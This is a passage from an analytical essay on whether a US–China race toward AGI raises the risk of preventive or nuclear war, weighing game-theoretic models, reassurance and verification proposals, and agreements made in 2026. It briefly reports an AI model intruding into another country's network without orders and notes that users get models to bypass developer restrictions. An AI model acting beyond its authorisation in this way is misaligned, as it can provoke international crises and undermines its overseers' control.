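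That is good evidence about the United States and China, though public requests wouldn't necessarily reveal a secret programme. It is weaker evidence about less powerful nuclear states, which might automate a launch because they fear losing their leaders in a first strike. Singer also thinks leaders won't blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. The ship incident exposes a gap in this argument, because leaders can't discount an AI's advice if they don't know they are receiving it. A president who never asks a chatbot whether to launch might still base the decision on reports that chatbots helped to write.

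Slovic and Lin seem right about how AI could contribute to a nuclear war, but they don't establish how likely such a war is. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* (Slovic, 2026) argues for reducing the risk now while working to abolish the weapons. One can accept that AI makes mistaken decisions more likely without thinking that abolition is the only solution, since better checks and more time to decide would also help.

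### Dangers that don't need a race

Many of these dangers would exist even if nobody were racing to build AGI:

| Danger | Without an AI race | What a race could add |
|---|---|---|
| False AI-assisted intelligence | Any army that uses chatbots will have some | Hurried adoption with too few checks |
| Less time to decide | Several countries already have boost-glide weapons | Pressure to build faster weapons |
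| Hidden intrusions | States already break into each other's networks | A stronger motive to attack AI laboratories and military systems |
| Disagreement over who is stronger | AI is hard to measure | More secrecy and exaggeration |
| Fear of falling behind for good | Probably weak | Most of the fear |

Armies are also racing to use existing AI, while companies and governments race to build better systems. An agreement to stop racing towards AGI wouldn't stop intelligence offices from using chatbots or armies from rushing to use today's models. The two races do intensify each other, though. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's report that officials think the United States must not fall behind in military AI in case it has to fight China. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to speed up the military's use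 of AI and promised to remove "bureaucratic barriers".

The two kinds of danger have opposite implications for the acceleration claim. The errors that any army using AI will make are a state risk, because they recur every year. If advanced AI would end them, they are a reason to want it sooner, whereas the extra danger that comes from racing is a reason not to race. The ship incident is hard to classify. Fear of falling behind China may have brought chatbots into intelligence work before the armed forces had agreed how to check them, but the published accounts don't show that the analyst would have worked differently without that fear.

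## Whether a faster race is more or less dangerous

Fast progress in AI may shorten a dangerous period, but it may also make a rival's gains more frightening and leave governments less time to think. People who disagree about this often mean different things by speed. A preventive attack is probably most likely when one side advances rapidly and the other can see the advance and still has time to stop it.

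### Four meanings of speed

The pace of progress is how quickly AI improves, whoever is improving it. A faster pace means power may shift more each year. This strengthens a declining state's motive to attack, since a rising state can compensate it more easily for a gradual shift than for a sudden one. But a faster pace also shortens the time in which an attack could do any good.

A state that is far behind has more reason to fear domination than one that is close behind, which may still hope to win. A faster pace can widen the gap in capability even if the lead in months stays the same. Pimpale estimates that the United States is seven months ahead of China. If a single number could measure AI capability and that number doubled every year, American AI would be 1.5 times as capable as Chinese AI. If it doubled every two months, American AI would be about eleven times as capable.

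A government that can see its rival pulling ahead has a clearer reason to attack and a better idea of what to hit. A government that knows little about its rival's progress may miss a real danger or attack a harmless project.

The last element is duration, or how long an attack remains tempting. A longer period gives crises, accidents and rash leaders more chances to start a war. Faster progress shortens the period only if advanced AI makes the world safer when it arrives. If Burdette and Demelash are right about AGI monopolies, the worst danger may come after the first state builds AGI.

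### Kreps's case for moving quickly

In her chapter for Perry World House, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in the years before AGI, when states don't know what their rivals can do, what they intend or what would provoke them, and so assume the worst. Her main example is the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If states reached AGI sooner, they would have fewer years in which to misjudge each other.

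She also expects AGI to help prevent crises once it exists. For example, a government that considers a blockade defensive could use AGI to simulate a rival's reaction, and might discover that the rival would see the blockade as preparation for war. Rivals might then agree on the likely consequences of their actions even if their aims still conflicted.

Her argument depends on "a moderate level of transparency". She assumes that governments and competing companies can see standard test results, how much computing power developers use and other signs of progress, while developers keep their designs and training data private. She is therefore defending a fast race that rivals can observe. A fast, secret race would shorten the period of uncertainty but increase the uncertainty during it.

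Kreps also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. On that timetable, even a faster race could take 15 years, which would leave time for diplomacy.

### Brundage's case against

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, draws a different lesson from the Cold War in his chapter for Perry World House. He thinks nuclear deterrence became fairly stable only after years of strategic thinking, diplomacy and contact between the two sides' armed forces, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike, even on incomplete information. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated forces respond to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before people can stop it.

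Brundage also argues that competition makes developers careless. When he wrote in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies under which they might relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers typically had days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that better testing explains part of this change, but thinks it can't explain all of it, because companies kept releasing models with faults they could easily have found. Such faults are unlikely to start a war when they occur in a customer chatbot, but they might contribute to one if an army used the model to interpret warnings.

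Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. He also expected it to master mathematics by the end of 2025, which was too early, but progress in 2026 fits his timetable better than hers. If AGI is only a few years away, states will spend much less time in Kreps's uncertain period than she assumed. Going even faster would then gain them little, and could take away time they need to learn how to manage the technology.

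### Whether racing leaves enough transparency

Kreps concedes that transparency is itself a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. She suggests that rivals could open up in gradual steps that others can verify. But the Perry World House volume raises probably the most important question about her argument, which is whether competitive pressure would make transparency less likely.

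Commercial competition encourages some openness, because companies publish test results to attract customers and investors. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Brundage therefore expects an intermediate level of transparency by default. However, he points out that a company may use data centres in another country, which obscures who controls the computing power. Outsiders also find it hard to tell what the chips are doing. And a developer with better methods can get more out of the same chips, so a rival that counts chips could miss a sudden advance.

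Companies have reason to advertise their best models to customers, but a government that thinks a model could decide a war has reason to hide it. Transparency is therefore likely to decline as governments become more convinced that AI is decisive, which is when Kreps's argument most depends on it.

Even perfect transparency might not make racing safe. In Debs and Monteiro's model, transparency prevents war by deterring the dangerous programme. But a real government might misjudge its rival and go ahead openly anyway.

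Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that transparency may also become more dangerous as the race nears its end. If monitoring shows that a rival is years from AGI, the leader has time to be careful, but a trailing state that sees the leader close to success may rush to deploy an unsafe AI of its own. Tan doesn't model attacks, but a government desperate enough to deploy an unsafe AI might also consider sabotage.

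### What an AI takeoff could do

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, argues that the risk of nuclear war will rise as AI automates scientific research and speeds up weapons development. His rough starting guess is that this "takeoff" might be as likely to cut the risk tenfold as to raise it tenfold. Because the risk is fairly low now, the possible increase matters much more than the possible reduction. For example, a risk of 0.5 per cent a year would become either 0.05 or 5 per cent, which average about 2.5 per cent, five times the original risk.

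He then describes two ways peace could fail. One is "fundamental instability", where there is no peaceful arrangement that every side would gain by keeping. This could happen if one state were about to overpower everyone else and couldn't credibly promise to hold back, which is Fearon's commitment problem. The other is "failure to navigate", where a peaceful arrangement exists but leaders don't find it or trust it in time. They might misjudge who is stronger and hold out for a better deal. A leader might also choose war for personal reasons, hoping AI would let him keep power without other people's support.

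Rapid change makes both failures more likely. States keep many of their promises because they expect to deal with each other again, but a state that expects to soon be safe from retaliation has less to fear from breaking its word. Secrets may also matter more, since a new discovery could quickly change the military balance.

*AI takeoff and nuclear war* also describes AI systems that could inspect weapons or help negotiate agreements. Cotton-Barratt expects the danger to grow before these tools are good enough and governments trust them. This weakens Kreps's hope that AGI would calm crises, because governments would need time to learn whether the AGI's forecasts were reliable.

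Cotton-Barratt thinks a lasting slowdown would help, but he finds it hard to identify actions that would produce one. A temporary pause could make things worse if some states kept working secretly, or if progress was more explosive afterwards. The pause might help if governments used the time to reach a common understanding of the dangers. He has little confidence in any particular estimate of the risk, so his argument is more useful for understanding how speed could lead to war than for judging how likely that is.

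### A shift too fast to stop

A very fast shift might leave a rival no time to attack. Suppose a government needs two months to notice that another state has automated AI research, one month to decide what to do and three months to prepare an attack. It would be ready after six months, which leaves another six months to strike if the other state needs a year to gain a decisive lead, but is too late if the other state needs only five months.

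This is a point in favour of speed, but only if the shift comes as a surprise. A government that expects one can prepare, perhaps by breaking into its rival's networks years earlier. It can also skip its usual procedures, as some participants in the exercises run by Predd and colleagues recommended. And it may attack earlier on weaker evidence, because it knows conclusive evidence would come too late. A very fast shift could therefore prevent an attack during the shift but provoke one beforehand.

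The fear would be weaker if governments expected spies to make any lead short-lived, as some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues do.

### When accelerating pays

Governments also influence how fast the race goes. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less effort to reduce risk. They choose once, at the same time, and exactly one of them gets AGI first.

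The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B, which is normally smaller. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is below 0.5. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which includes the dangers of misuse, loss of control and great-power conflict.

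A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. It therefore gains by accelerating if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If this is true, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Since both would be better off if both held back, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, like the simplest version of Root's sabotage model. If c is larger than the gain from accelerating alone, it becomes a coordination game, in which each country does best by matching the other. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, that gain is 2 before subtracting c.

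| Countries' choices | Payoffs if c is 1 | Payoffs if c is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one accelerates | 7 for the faster country, 3 for the slower | 5 for the faster country, 1 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

When c is 3, neither country gains by accelerating alone. But if either expects the other to accelerate, it should do the same, because it will suffer the shared loss either way. Whether the real race is a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on how governments judge the risks and how much they value winning. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that it isn't one.

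In another version, the countries keep choosing until AGI arrives and earn something from their AI in each round. Restraint is harder when AGI is likely to arrive sooner. Suppose c is 1 and each country sticks to one pace throughout. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, both can hold back if a country earns at least 0.11 more per round by doing so than by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must earn at least 1 more. In practice, accelerating may well earn more in the short run. Countries might still hold back if each threatened to speed up in response to the other, but each would need to be able to tell when the other had sped up.

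*Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a similar problem for companies. When the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each company wants to stop if its rivals stop and to continue if they don't. If companies can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each holds out, hoping the others will give up.

A bigger possible disaster makes restraint easier in the model by Abraham and colleagues, but not in Tan's, where the race is already under way. Suppose deploying AGI lowers the leader's payoff by 1, and is then equally likely to raise it by 10 or to cause a disaster that lowers every state's payoff by 100. The leader's average payoff is −46 if it deploys first and −50 if it lets its rival deploy an equally dangerous AI. The leader therefore prefers to go first, and still would if the disaster lowered payoffs by 1,000. This result assumes that someone will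 deploy the AI, so it doesn't apply if the rivals can agree to wait.

Neither model includes a preventive attack. Abraham and colleagues count great-power conflict in c, but the countries incur c only when AGI arrives, so the model leaves out any earlier war. If acceleration made such a war more likely, governments that took this into account would have more reason to hold back.

### When a pause pays

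*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful about restraint because it makes a different assumption about catastrophe. In its model, a state can race, which brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its AI as safe as possible. A state that pauses is less likely to win, but still can. Since only the safety of the winner's AI matters, a state can sometimes gain by pausing even if its rival races. That never happens in the model by Abraham and colleagues, where a single accelerating country inflicts the full harm on both.

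The result depends on how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be, compared with the benefit of a safe win. Suppose the rivals are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. The formulas in the paper's appendix imply that both states race if a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if it expects the other to. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

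A gap between the rivals can prevent a joint pause. If a catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good, equal rivals can both pause. But if the leader would have an 88 per cent chance of winning when both made the same choice, it pauses while its rival races to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind also led participants to choose less safe development. A large lead could therefore make the leader more careful and its rival more reckless.

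Uncertainty about the technology makes a pause easier, because states are less sure that racing would bring victory. When uncertainty doubles in the example with equal rivals, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues also expect uncertainty about who is ahead to help, which seems to contradict Kreps. Both could be right, because uncertainty may discourage states from cutting corners but also make them more likely to misread each other in a crisis. The model contains no crises, so it can't show which effect is stronger.

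Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more realistic because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and government action since 2023. But one of their examples is an executive order on AI safety that President Trump has since revoked. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until people can build it safely.

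### Four kinds of race

There are four combinations of pace and visibility. The table applies when one state is ahead, its rival expects the lead to last, and an attack has some chance of working.

| Case | Rival's motive to attack | Rival's opportunity | Danger of preventive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and visible | Strong, because it can see a large shift coming | Good if it has months to act | Highest |
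| Fast and hidden | Weak until it suspects something, then strong | Poor, unless it prepares early | Low if the surprise is complete, high if it isn't |
| Slow and hidden | Moderate, and driven by suspicion | Lasts for years, but targets are unclear | Moderate |
| Slow and visible | Weak, because each shift is small | Good | Lowest |

Kreps would probably disagree about the fast and visible case, since she thinks seeing a rival's progress is reassuring. It may be reassuring if the two states are nearly level, because power then hardly shifts however fast both advance, but watching a rival pull away is dangerous.

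A slow, visible race looks safest because the rivals have time to bargain, copy each other and correct mistakes. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI forecast *AI 2027*, has proposed something close to this. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, developers would publish what happens in the data centres where they train their most advanced models, and companies in several countries could reach similar capabilities. But a slow race could still end with a sudden leap, and although the danger each year would be smaller, it would last for more years.

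Complete secrecy might prevent an attack, but a government can't count on it when its rival is looking for signs of a breakthrough. Partial secrecy may be worse than openness, because the rival has reason to be afraid but can't tell a real threat from a false one. Governments trying to win a race will often have reason to move fast and hide their best work, so the race could easily become both fast and partly secret.

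## Reassurance, resilience and agreements between rivals

If governments can lower the danger of war while AI keeps improving, the risk of war is an argument against racing but not against fast progress itself. Some measures would probably help without slowing anyone down, especially making AI programmes harder to wreck and giving rivals a way to explain accidents. It is much harder to remove rivals' fear that a state with a decisive lead would use it against them, and nobody has yet found a reliable way.

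### Three ways to discourage an attack

In his chapter for Perry World House, Mueller sorts the options into three approaches: protect, threaten and reassure. Each changes a different part of an attacker's calculation. Under the rough rule given earlier, with its invented numbers, a worried government would accept up to a 10 per cent chance of general war.

| Approach | What changes | Highest chance of general war the government would accept |
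|---|---|---|
| Protect | An attack's chance of working falls from 40% to 10% | 2.5% |
| Reassure | The chance that the rival abuses a lead falls from 50% to 20% | 4% |
| Protect and reassure | Both of these | 1% |
| Threaten | Attacking becomes riskier and more costly | Still 10%, but an attack is more likely to exceed it |

To protect its AI programme, a state can hide sites, harden them, defend them against missiles or spread the work across several places, including allied countries. The state pays most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can still target whatever is left exposed. Mueller also counts destroying a rival's weapons before the rival can use them as protection, though that could start a war.

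The United States and China already pay for large armed forces, so threatening to retaliate for sabotage seems to require little extra spending. But neither could easily convince the other that it would risk nuclear war over a small, ambiguous attack. A threat to retaliate in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race, since it might gladly sacrifice its own data centres to destroy its rival's. A government would also have to identify the attacker before it could retaliate.

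A state could reassure a rival through joint research, openness about its AI programmes, or leaving its data centres exposed so that the rival knows it could still disable them, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Mueller warns that foreign governments trust actions more than words, so racing hard undermines reassurance. Slowing down wouldn't quickly repair a bad reputation.

The three approaches partly conflict. A state can't both harden its data centres and leave them exposed. Sharing technology may calm a rival but also makes it stronger, and forces that can retaliate can usually also attack. Backup sites and better ways of tracing cyberattacks largely avoid these conflicts because they threaten nobody, and neither requires AI progress to stop. Mueller advises whoever is ahead not to oversell AGI's military power, though companies looking for investors have a strong incentive to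 oversell it.

### Whether the leader can promise restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines reassurance in the most detail, focusing on how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. This is an especially hard version of the commitment problem. A penalty for breaking a commitment may look large today but trivial once AI has made the state far richer and stronger. Its leaders may also be replaced, or change their minds once dominance is within reach.

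They model this as a game in which the American government is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The United States makes a promise, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Suppose dominance is worth 50 to an aggressive government, and the reputational penalty for breaking a public promise is 5. It would make the promise, wait, and then gain a net 45 by breaking it. Only a penalty of at least 50 would stop it. With a penalty that large, the rival doesn't need to know which kind of government it faces, because neither kind would gain by breaking the promise.

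A government can't prove its good intentions in this game by making a sacrifice in advance. If it gives up 5 at the start, it has lost that 5 whatever it does later, so breaking the promise is still worth 50 more than keeping it. An aggressive government would readily make the same sacrifice, since it has the most to gain from avoiding a preventive attack.

Damage to reputation is unlikely to deter a state from breaking an agreement. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States benefited, and a dominant state would have little to fear from other countries.

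In the game, the United States is certain to gain a decisive advantage, but a real rival would have doubts. It might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to crush other countries. Suppose being crushed would be ten times as bad for the rival as fighting a preventive war, so it attacks if it thinks the chance of being crushed is above 10 per cent. If it puts the three probabilities at 50, 50 and 60 per cent, the overall chance is 15 per cent, and it attacks. Reassurance that lowers the third probability to 35 per cent brings the overall chance below 9 per cent, which is enough to prevent the attack. If the rival were certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the third probability would have to fall below 10 per cent.

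Like the game, this example assumes that an attack always works, so it exaggerates the temptation to attack. But it shows why Patell and Guest think modest measures could be enough while rivals remain uncertain. It also implies that the same measures would be less reassuring as evidence grew that AI could be decisive.

### Measures the United States could take now

One of their proposals is that American developers could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to their model specifications, the documents that set out how they want an AI system to behave. This would send a signal even if it were easy to reverse, but it would be far from a guarantee. Users often get models to do things developers tried to prevent, and anyone with access to the trained model can easily undo some of these restrictions. A model that refused to design a weapon might still make the discoveries behind it, or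 help build a successor model without the restriction.

Congress could also take more control over decisions to use force. Presidents have sometimes ordered limited strikes without asking it first, as in Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018. A law requiring consultation would make it politically harder to exploit an advantage in AI, but it might not cover an AI-enabled first strike if it were worded like a 2014 bill. That bill defined a significant conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike might be over sooner and involve no troops. Congress would also need earlier and wider notice of covert operations, which the president can sometimes disclose to only eight of its leaders.

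Other options include appointing officials with a record of restraint and strengthening oversight of secret weapons programmes. Stronger oversight could backfire, because announcing special rules for AI weapons might convince a rival that such weapons were close. Diplomatic assurances are easy to give and therefore prove little, but regular talks would let each side notice if the other's aims were changing. Patell and Guest think several of these measures together might reassure a rival, though none would be enough alone.

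### Promises with penalties built in

Their more speculative ideas are ways to penalize breaking a promise or make it impossible. With an escrow, another country would hold something valuable that the United States would lose if it broke its word. They suggest keeping a large number of AI chips abroad indefinitely, because if the deposit had a fixed return date, the United States could wait until then to break its promise. Americans would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival.

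It is hard to decide how large the deposit should be, because one worth 5 per cent of the American economy would be worth only 0.5 per cent if AI made the economy ten times larger. A dominant United States might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to act against both the host and the rival at once.

"Active shields" are weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. Some could fire only after an enemy attacked, while others might shut down on entering a rival's airspace. The rival would need proof that the limits worked, that most of the American arsenal had them, and that the United States wasn't building replacements without them. Both sides would also have an incentive to fool the sensors. Limits on location look more practical, because it is easier to detect where a weapon is than to determine who attacked first.

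Automatic penalties would fall on the country that struck first. If the United States did so, for example, a mechanism might cut power to US military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a loosely similar feature: UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. In an AI agreement, however, a false alarm or forged signal could trigger the penalty and cripple a country that had done nothing wrong.

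Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they aren't sure it should. Their ideas are most useful for showing how much a government might have to give up before a frightened rival would believe its reassurances.

### Making a rival's lead survivable

Resilience requires much less trust. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He would also have the United States improve its intelligence on AI and keep investing so that it doesn't fall far behind. Above all, he wants it to prepare its whole society for AI-related attacks and accidents, with better cybersecurity, backup systems, disaster planning and protection for data centres. He wants any attacker to expect retaliation, as in the Cold War.

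He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. A promise not to attack would be most tempting to break when a rival seemed about to win, which is also when it would matter most. The rest of the plan depends less on trust than on his expectation that AI's power will arrive gradually and unevenly. If automated research let one state pull away within months, its rival might not be able to catch up by investing more. And if both states invest to avoid falling behind, each may think the other is racing to win.

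Under Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or limit its pace. The countermeasures could reduce America's motive to attack, because a government that expects to survive its rival's success has less reason to prevent that success.

This approach seems the most practical way to reduce the danger while progress continues, since the United States could start without a treaty. Its main weakness is that some countermeasures, such as AI-assisted missile defence, may frighten the other side. China could react to such a system as Russia did to American defences.

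### Why AI is hard to bring under arms control

In their chapter for Perry World House, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and both are spread throughout the economy. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about the country's conventional forces, but inspectors checking how a country uses AI might need to see its algorithms, training data and plans for using them, which could expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets. Two governments might therefore prefer a limit on military AI but refuse the inspections it would require.

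AI could also make other weapons harder to recognise. An uncrewed cargo ship with AI navigation and hidden missile launchers might look like any other cargo ship. But policy choices can make military technology easier to identify. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they had put their missiles in hardened underground silos, while space rockets still stood above ground. Each side wanted its missiles to survive an attack, but the silos also helped outsiders tell missiles from space rockets.

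Vaynman and Volpe propose doing something similar on purpose through an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would make military AI recognisable with digital watermarks, special hardware or separate networks. They would supply advanced military AI only to countries that followed the same rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts nuclear exports. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing markets. American chemical companies, for example, supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year.

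The cartel would work only if being first to AGI did not give a state the power to eliminate its rivals, secret cheating brought only small, short-lived gains, and the rules did not expose valuable company secrets. The most dangerous race would not meet these conditions, so a government that feared a rival's decisive strategic advantage would have little reason to trust the cartel. Marking military systems would also reveal little about the most capable civilian models, which Vaynman and Volpe think armies could adapt within hours.

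### What rivals could verify about computing power

Patell and Guest explain that before a rival could trust a promise about AI, it would need to believe that the systems it knows about are unable or unwilling to do what it fears, and that there are no dangerous systems it doesn't know about. Computing power may be easier to monitor because it depends on physical chips, most of them in large data centres.

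Keeping track of advanced chips would help to rule out secret AI systems. Suppose a country has five million of these chips and inspectors can account for 98 per cent of them. The other 100,000 might be broken, lost or in a hidden data centre. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on what a hidden data centre could achieve with that many chips.

Verifying what the chips are doing is harder. Researchers have proposed hardware within the chip that would enforce limits, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that such hardware may take several years to develop. Proving that a model lacks a dangerous ability is harder still, because its owner could change the model after the inspection.

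Agreements that reduce the danger of war without slowing AI are hard to design. Limits on computing power would be the easiest to verify, but they would probably slow progress. Promises about how states will use AI would allow progress to continue, but rivals could hardly verify them.

### What governments agreed in late 2026

Most of these measures are still proposals, including the cartel, the escrow and a mutual promise not to attack AI programmes. So far, the United States and China have mainly agreed to talk. When President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. CBS News' *Trump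 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, though Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) still called it artificial intelligence. The dialogue therefore covers AI in general, and the White House's use of "super intelligence" isn't evidence that either government expects superintelligence soon.

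An incident channel could help if an AI system broke into another country's network without orders, as OpenAI's model did in Australia. The government responsible could explain what had happened before the other side assumed it was under attack. But a government that had ordered the intrusion would offer the same explanation, so the channel works only if the two sides have some trust or a way to check the explanation. It also would not ease fears about what a rival will do after winning the race.

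The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November, before another planned meeting between the US and Chinese presidents in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models. However, Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

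On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms, but that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement is too weak. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without the two main rivals, the Call can do little to reduce the risk of war between them, although it does commit some leading American developers.

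Agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects. Perry World House notes that governments readily reject letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, but haven't yet made formal commitments against it. It also argues that armies adopt new technology slowly enough that an agreement made now would remain useful for years.

### A delay by one company

Companies can also slow down without waiting for governments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

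The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, modelled the effect of the six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). The group's median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of its length. The effect is probably small partly because Anthropic's research continues and its competitors haven't stopped.

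A few days would hardly change how a rival government saw the race. Beijing might also see little difference between a company's decisions and Washington's. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's AI as an extension of American power. The security improvements could even add to China's fears by making American models harder to steal.

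## Weighing added war risk against a shorter wait

If a race halves the wait for advanced AI, and the AI then completely ends the risk of war, racing lowers the total risk as long as it less than doubles the yearly risk. If the race saves only a year or two, a much smaller increase in yearly risk is enough to cancel the benefit. Published forecasts of nuclear war suggest that the benefit of a shorter wait is modest, especially for anyone concerned mainly with human extinction.

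### The exposure formula

When the annual hazard h stays the same for T years, the chance of a catastrophe at some point in those years is:

1 − exp(−hT)

Here exp(−hT) is the chance of getting through all T years safely. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same kind of formula for catastrophes during the development of AI. Going faster also increases the danger from misaligned AI, which the numbers below don't include.

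Let the slow path to advanced AI take Ts years and the race take Tf years, and let racing multiply the hazard by k. If AI ends the danger when it arrives, racing lowers the total risk only if k × h × Tf is less than h × Ts, which means:

k < Ts/Tf

The inputs in this illustration are all invented. The hazard is 1 per cent a year, the slow path takes 20 years and the race takes 10.

| Path | Years of waiting | k | Total risk |
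|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20 | none | 18.1% |
| Race | 10 | 1 | 9.5% |
| Race | 10 | 2 | 18.1% |
| Race | 10 | 3 | 25.9% |

The break-even point is k = 2. Because it doesn't depend on h, people who disagree about how likely war is can still agree on how much a race would have to raise the hazard to cancel its benefit. The break-even point is lower when the race removes less of the wait. If racing shortens the wait only from 20 years to 18, an 11 per cent rise in the hazard is enough to cancel the benefit.

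A race might also be calm for years and then become very dangerous, so k has to be an average over the whole race. If the first nine years of a ten-year race are no more dangerous than usual, racing still loses its advantage once the hazard in the last year exceeds eleven times the usual level.

AI may also leave some of the danger in place. Let r be the fraction of the old hazard that remains afterwards. Comparing both paths up to year Ts, the limit becomes:

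k = 1 + (1 − r)(Ts − Tf)/Tf

With r = 0.5, the limit in the illustration falls from 2 to 1.5. With r = 1, AI does nothing to prevent war, and any added hazard makes racing the worse option. r could exceed 1 for a time if Burdette and Demelash are right that a state with a monopoly on AGI is the likelier attacker.

The comparison can stop at year Ts only if both paths lead to equally safe worlds. A race might leave the great powers more hostile to each other than slower progress would. If r is 0.5 after a race but 0.25 after the slow path, the race adds roughly 2.5 percentage points of risk in each later decade.

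### How likely nuclear war is

The 1 per cent hazard is high compared with recent forecasts. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate forecasting, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent, or about 0.25 per cent a year, and the median superforecaster said 1 per cent. But a quarter of the experts said 18.5 per cent or more, or about 1 per cent a year.

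The Forecasting Research Institute asked about worse outcomes in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants saw each other's forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The first two rows below come from Williams and colleagues' survey and the last two from the tournament. The yearly averages assume the same risk each year.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Yearly average, experts | Yearly average, superforecasters |
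|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting between the US and China kills at least 500 people by 2030 | 10% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million by 2045 | 5% | 1% | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 8% | 4% | 0.11% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear weapons leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.007% | 0.001% |

These numbers are rough. According to the superforecasters' yearly averages, a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people is no more likely than one that kills at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million. That can't be right, because any catastrophe that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one. The two groups made their forecasts two years apart and over different periods, which may explain some of the inconsistency. Only 13 nuclear specialists answered the tournament's questions about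 mass death and extinction.

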